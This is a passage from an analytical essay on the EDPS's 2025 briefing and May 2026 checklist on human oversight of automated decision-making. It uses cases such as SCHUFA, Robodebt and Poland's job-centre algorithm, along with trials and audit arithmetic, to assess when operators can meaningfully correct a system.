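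The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it acted on its own and apply effective oversight. The EDPS adds that it does not, as a rule, classify decision-support systems as automated decision-making. The presumption is a sensible default because it puts the burden on the organisation rather than on the person affected. But the EDPS sets no threshold for heavy reliance, and operators may often agree with a system only because it is usually right.

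The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had already given part of this idea legal force. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), concerned a consumer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision, as National Law Review reported. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that counting only the bank's final step as a decision would leave a gap in protection.

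The judgment is binding, unlike the EDPS's presumption, but it covers fewer situations. It concerns a score that one company produces and another uses. It does not settle what happens when a single authority both runs the tool and employs the person who follows it, as in Durham. An EU institution that relies strongly on an outside vendor's scores should assume that the judgment also applies to Article 24 of the EUDPR.

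### When the override exists only on paper

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. The algorithm used data such as age, education and work history. Client advisors supervised it and were formally allowed to change a person's category. According to the EDPS, the advisors had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

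The EDPS presents this as a case of missing override mechanisms, which it attributes mainly to poor interfaces. But a better interface would not have helped an advisor whose manager had forbidden overrides. The case would illustrate the assumption about authority better than the EDPS's own example, the algorithm that gave about 40% of UK students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. In that example, the people who lacked authority were an external advisory group, not operators who reviewed individual grades.

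The Polish case also shows an advantage of the legal test, which does not require measuring outcomes. An advisor who is not allowed to override the algorithm has no authority to change the decision, so the oversight fails the test. The EDPS gives no figure for how often advisors overrode the algorithm.

An advisor with enough time and a manager's permission must still recognise when the system is wrong. The EDPS draws here on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Since the operator can't verify every step in real time, they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest.

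Her argument fits self-driving cars well. Wagner cites research in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. It is less convincing for a job centre, where an advisor has more time and can ask about things not in the data, such as a sick parent. Oswald and colleagues make a similar point about Durham's custody officers, who had local knowledge and access to databases that HART did not use. People are probably most useful as overseers when they have information that the system lacks.

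### Robodebt and the operator's intentions

Operators can have the time, knowledge and authority to correct a system and still not do it. The EDPS therefore expects them to have "fitting intentions", a term from Sterz and colleagues for a commitment to address risks while considering the interests of everyone affected.

Its example is Robodebt, which Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The system compared income data from the tax office with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency. When the two differed, it often produced a debt notice. A mismatch does not prove that someone owes money, since either record may be wrong, so staff were responsible for reviewing the notices. Many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

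The EDPS lists this among the wrong assumptions about how humans behave, but by its own account the cause was management. Employees who try to meet their employer's targets are behaving normally. The EDPS does acknowledge that organisational pressure shapes intentions. To avoid another Robodebt, an institution should change the targets before it worries about the character of its staff.

A focus on intentions also makes it easier to blame the staff. Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites in a footnote, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure.

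The EDPS's example of the Uber crash fits this idea. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its safety drivers kept watching the road. Uber's failure is easy to overlook once there is a driver to blame.

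### How far the examples go

Only two of the EDPS's twelve examples are experiments. The other ten are individual systems, most of them well known because something went wrong. They show how oversight can fail, but not how often, because the EDPS does not count the cases, rarely reported in the news, in which an operator caught an error.

Some of the examples are also weak. The EDPS claims that many doctors could not confidently challenge IBM Watson for Oncology's recommendations and that this led to delayed or potentially harmful treatment in some cases, but its only source is a blog post on Medium. Babylon's symptom checker gave advice directly to patients, so it is an odd example of a system that failed to hand over to its operator. The EDPS first describes Boeing 737 MAX pilots as distrustful of the automation and then blames the pilots for relying on it too much.

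The best evidence that people and AI can work well together also comes from mammography. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI, while in the other group the AI sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no significant difference in false alarms.

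These results came out four months after the briefing, but interim results had been available since 2023. The interim results included a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The EDPS could have mentioned them alongside the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

The Swedish trial compared two ways of organising screening as a whole, so it does not show that radiologists are good at correcting an AI. AI can improve the overall result even if people are bad at catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI flags 90 out of 100 cancers, and radiologists confirm 85% of those but find only 39% of the ten it missed, as in Chen's experiment. They would find about 80 cancers, more than the 74 in 100 that the Swedish radiologists found without AI. The ten women whose cancers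 the AI missed would probably still have been better off without it. Likewise, even if a benefits system is accurate on average, the applicants it gets wrong need a caseworker to disagree with it.

The Swedish result also may not apply as well elsewhere, because the trial tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. In other randomised trials that Sánchez reviewed, AI also helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy. AI helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4, by now an old model, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians benefited so little, but they can't have been blindly deferring to the model, because copying its answers would have given them much higher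 scores.

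## Making human oversight work: conditions, measures and the 2026 checklist

After describing these failures, the EDPS devotes the second half of its 2025 briefing to improving human oversight rather than abandoning it. The briefing builds on four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know enough to choose that action, they are able to carry it out, and they want to.

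### The four conditions

The EDPS groups its measures by whether they concern the organisation, the technology or the operator. Sorted by condition instead, the main ones look like this:

| Condition in the briefing | Term in Sterz and colleagues | Measures that support it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Causal power | Override controls, handover with time to react | A stop button that does nothing |
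| Access to relevant information | Epistemic access | Explanations, clear interface, expertise, training on past failures | Automation bias, time pressure |
| Agency | Self-control | Healthy working hours, no penalty for overriding | Exhaustion, boredom |
| Fitting intentions | Fitting intentions | Clear role, ethics training, managers who value oversight | Targets that reward volume |

The EDPS changed the third condition from self-control to agency. For Sterz and colleagues, self-control means that operators can choose any available action and follow through with it, which they can't do if they are exhausted or their minds have wandered. The EDPS describes agency as being able to override the system when appropriate, which is almost the same as the first condition. This change obscures the point about attention, although the EDPS returns to it later with measures against boredom.

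Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. By this account, a Polish job-centre advisor whose manager had forbidden overrides was not responsible for failing to correct the algorithm. The researchers warn against treating the account as a legal definition.

The information condition is the hardest to check. Operators need "sufficient knowledge" of the risk and of how to avert it, and an institution may discover that they lack it only when they miss something. The four conditions are therefore probably more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work.

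### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back.

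The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The AI graded every characteristic separately, so participants could see when it had marked someone down for being a woman. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

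Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias. But the AI's weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender discrimination.

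The EDPS leaves out the finding about aversion when it cites the experiment. It also calls the study a field experiment, although participants did an online task for a few euros. The EDPS's point that employees put the company's interests ahead of fairness comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with only 13 volunteers.

Participants had most of what the four conditions require. They were free to reject the advice, could see that the generic AI used gender, and had received a warning. But their pay rewarded them for picking strong performers, and nothing rewarded them for being fair. Training operators to recognise bias is therefore unlikely to be enough if their incentives reward something other than fairness.

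The experiment also shows why an institution should compare results across groups of applicants. Each choice between two people can look reasonable even when the choices are biased overall. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, recommends monitoring outcomes in this way and giving decision-makers data on their own biases.

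### Procedures that keep operators thinking

An operator who sees a "high risk" score first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. To avoid this, the operator can record a decision before seeing the system's output, then keep or change it afterwards. This also lets the institution learn how often the output changes operators' decisions, and in which direction.

According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think first partly counters this effect but also makes them less accepting of the system. It also takes much of the time the institution hoped to save, so it makes most sense for serious decisions that are not urgent. It cannot remove prejudices that operators already have, such as the preference for German applicants in the experiment.

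The four-eyes principle adds a second operator. In sequential review, the second operator sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, both decide without knowing what the other thinks. For example, if each operator misses 20% of the system's errors, only 4% get past both when they miss errors independently, but 20% still do when the same misleading scores lead both to miss the same errors. Parallel review is therefore likely to work best when both operators also judge the case before seeing the system's output.

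Operators can also lose concentration because errors are rare. Threat Image Projection, a technique from X-ray security screening, inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A benefits agency could plant invented applications with known mistakes, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. The agency could then measure how many of these mistakes its staff catch, but not how well they catch kinds it didn't plant.

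### What the numbers can hide

The EDPS wants regular external audits to cover the operators as well as the technology. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit by the Eticas Foundation found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves.

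The figure alone cannot settle the matter. Consider an invented tool, unrelated to VioGén's real error rate, that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50, while another overrides 50 at random:

| | No reviewer | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Errors caught | 0 | 50 | 2.5 on average |
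| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 0 | 95 on average |

Both reviewers follow the tool 95% of the time, but the one who overrides it at random nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions by overturning correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating oversight, rightly includes the risks that human intervention introduces.

An institution can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which decisions were wrong. Planted cases and successful appeals reveal some errors, but it is often hard to establish whether a decision was right. If police protect a woman whom a tool rated as high-risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. In hiring, the vendor and the employer may disagree on what counts as fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove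 that automation bias occurred.

When there are too many decisions to review individually, an institution can check a sample afterwards. The EDPS warns that harm may already have happened by then, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Suppose a rare error affects five people and the institution checks a random 10% of its logs. Each case has a 90% chance of being left out, so the sample misses all five with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the institution would have to check about 45% of its logs. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, but this helps only if the rare errors occur there.

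### The checklist of May 2026

In May 2026, the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which turns much of this advice into about 40 items for EU institutions. The first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, including decision-support systems. The second part applies where operators supervise a system and have the authority to intervene.

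The checklist is for self-assessment. The EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test and does not determine when the law requires human oversight. It has no pass mark either. Its more concrete items include the following:

- Operators can halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal.
- Operators have a maximum workload for each shift, do no other tasks during oversight, and take "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or emotionally demanding.
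- The institution records and analyses all overrides.
- The system displays a confidence score with its outputs.
- More than one person independently oversees decisions with legal or other serious effects, and there is a documented way to break a tie.
- The institution reassesses its oversight procedure when the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

Several of these items make the briefing's advice more specific. An institution can easily claim to provide the "sufficient time" that the EDPS asked for in 2025, but an auditor can check a workload quota. The power to halt the system is also valuable, because an operator who can only reject bad decisions one at a time leaves the next one to a colleague. The briefing had called for standard ways to measure oversight, and the checklist names some, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides,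 but the EDPS sets no target values.

Confidence scores help only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. For example, about 95% of outputs scored at 95% should be correct. Suppose a system gives this score to 200 benefit refusals. About ten of them are wrong if the score is calibrated, but 50 are wrong if the system is right only 75% of the time, and the high score makes the operator less likely to check them. A system can also be calibrated overall but overconfident about one group, such as applicants with foreign income records. The EDPS does not ask institutions to check for either problem.

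The EDPS also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm should not go into production until the institution has fixed the problem. This is a good rule, but the EDPS doesn't define "frequent", and an error rate tolerable for sorting emails could be unacceptable for asylum decisions.

A low override rate doesn't prove that a system meets the rule, since operators may be accepting its mistakes. An institution could check whether it does before launch by running the system alongside its staff's normal decisions without acting on the output. The better a system meets the rule, the less its operators have to do, and the more they need planted cases to stay alert.

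The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the checklist to companies as well, and calls the focus on measurement one of its strongest aspects. It also notes that reviewers may have to justify disagreement more thoroughly than agreement, which makes agreeing easier. DLA Piper has a commercial interest in companies taking such documents seriously, but its point about reviewers is sound.

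### The Dutch alternative

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had addressed similar issues a year earlier in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation document from March 2025. The document consists mainly of explanations and questions about people, technology, process and governance. The authority says it is not a checklist, because not every question fits every case.

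The Dutch authority addresses how much human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, a legal question that the EDPS avoids. Its answer depends partly on whether reviewers can consider factors that the algorithm can't. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment. If reviewers can't make such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated. That legal risk gives an institution a clearer reason to change its process than an unticked item on a checklist would.

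The authority also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the list of those an algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on it is suspect. The EDPS checklist has no equivalent. The method's drawback is that some people come under review purely by chance.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is more cautious about override logs. It treats the number of overrides as a starting point for investigation and warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from challenging an algorithm. In Poland, a handbook told job-centre staff that the system recorded every change, and staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment. The EDPS wants all overrides recorded, but its explicit protection against reprisals covers only operators who halt the whole system. An institution could make operators less reluctant to override by also asking them to explain a sample of the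 decisions they accepted.

The Dutch authority published its guidance in July 2025, after the consultation, as it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The consultation document cites Green and Wagner's discussion at the Karlstad event, so the authority and the EDPS did not reach their shared concerns entirely independently.

### Whether to use the system at all

Most of these measures assume that an institution has already decided to use a system. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this decision deserves more scrutiny. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Many of them allow governments to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. But according to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide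 the oversight these policies call for. The policies then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer, and vendors and agencies can blame the operator when it fails.

Green wants to replace this with "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. The proposal would not ban algorithms or abolish human oversight.

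Johann Laux, who also spoke at Karlstad, makes a related proposal called "institutionalised distrust". It applies an idea from democratic theory, that people have better reason to trust an institution if its rules allow for error and self-interest. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

1. **Justification:** organisations explain why they need the system and what they expect from it.
2. **Periodic mandates:** overseers such as auditors serve limited terms or rotate.
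3. **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies share the supervision.
4. **Limited competence:** each overseer has a narrow mandate, so that none gains too much power.
5. **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge decisions in court.
6. **Transparency:** organisations disclose how oversight works and publish the results of tests.

These principles would make it harder for one careless or biased person to do damage, although rotation may also leave an institution with fewer experienced overseers. They offer less protection against a shared bias. The EDPS acknowledges that the approach may fail if an organisation's norms are biased, since a panel of five people who all follow those norms may agree with one another.

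The EDPS accepts most of Green's diagnosis. In the briefing, it warns that relying on operators as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and cites Green when it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also says institutions should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. But the 2026 checklist includes neither public approval nor a written justification for using the system.

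Defenders of oversight reply that Green is too pessimistic about people. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors. They also point to better ways of dividing the work between people and systems. In one method, the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely.

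In *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026), a more recent study of recruitment, recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommendations reduced the bias in them but did not remove it. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after review. Recruiters who searched manually, without recommendations, scored 0.813. But the fairest results came from manual searches by recruiters who had first reviewed the AI's recommendations, and the whole process was fairer than manual searching alone.

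The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment failed to correct a biased AI, while these recruiters partly succeeded. An institution can't assume that its staff will do as well as the recruiters, so even people who think human oversight can work have good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence before deployment.
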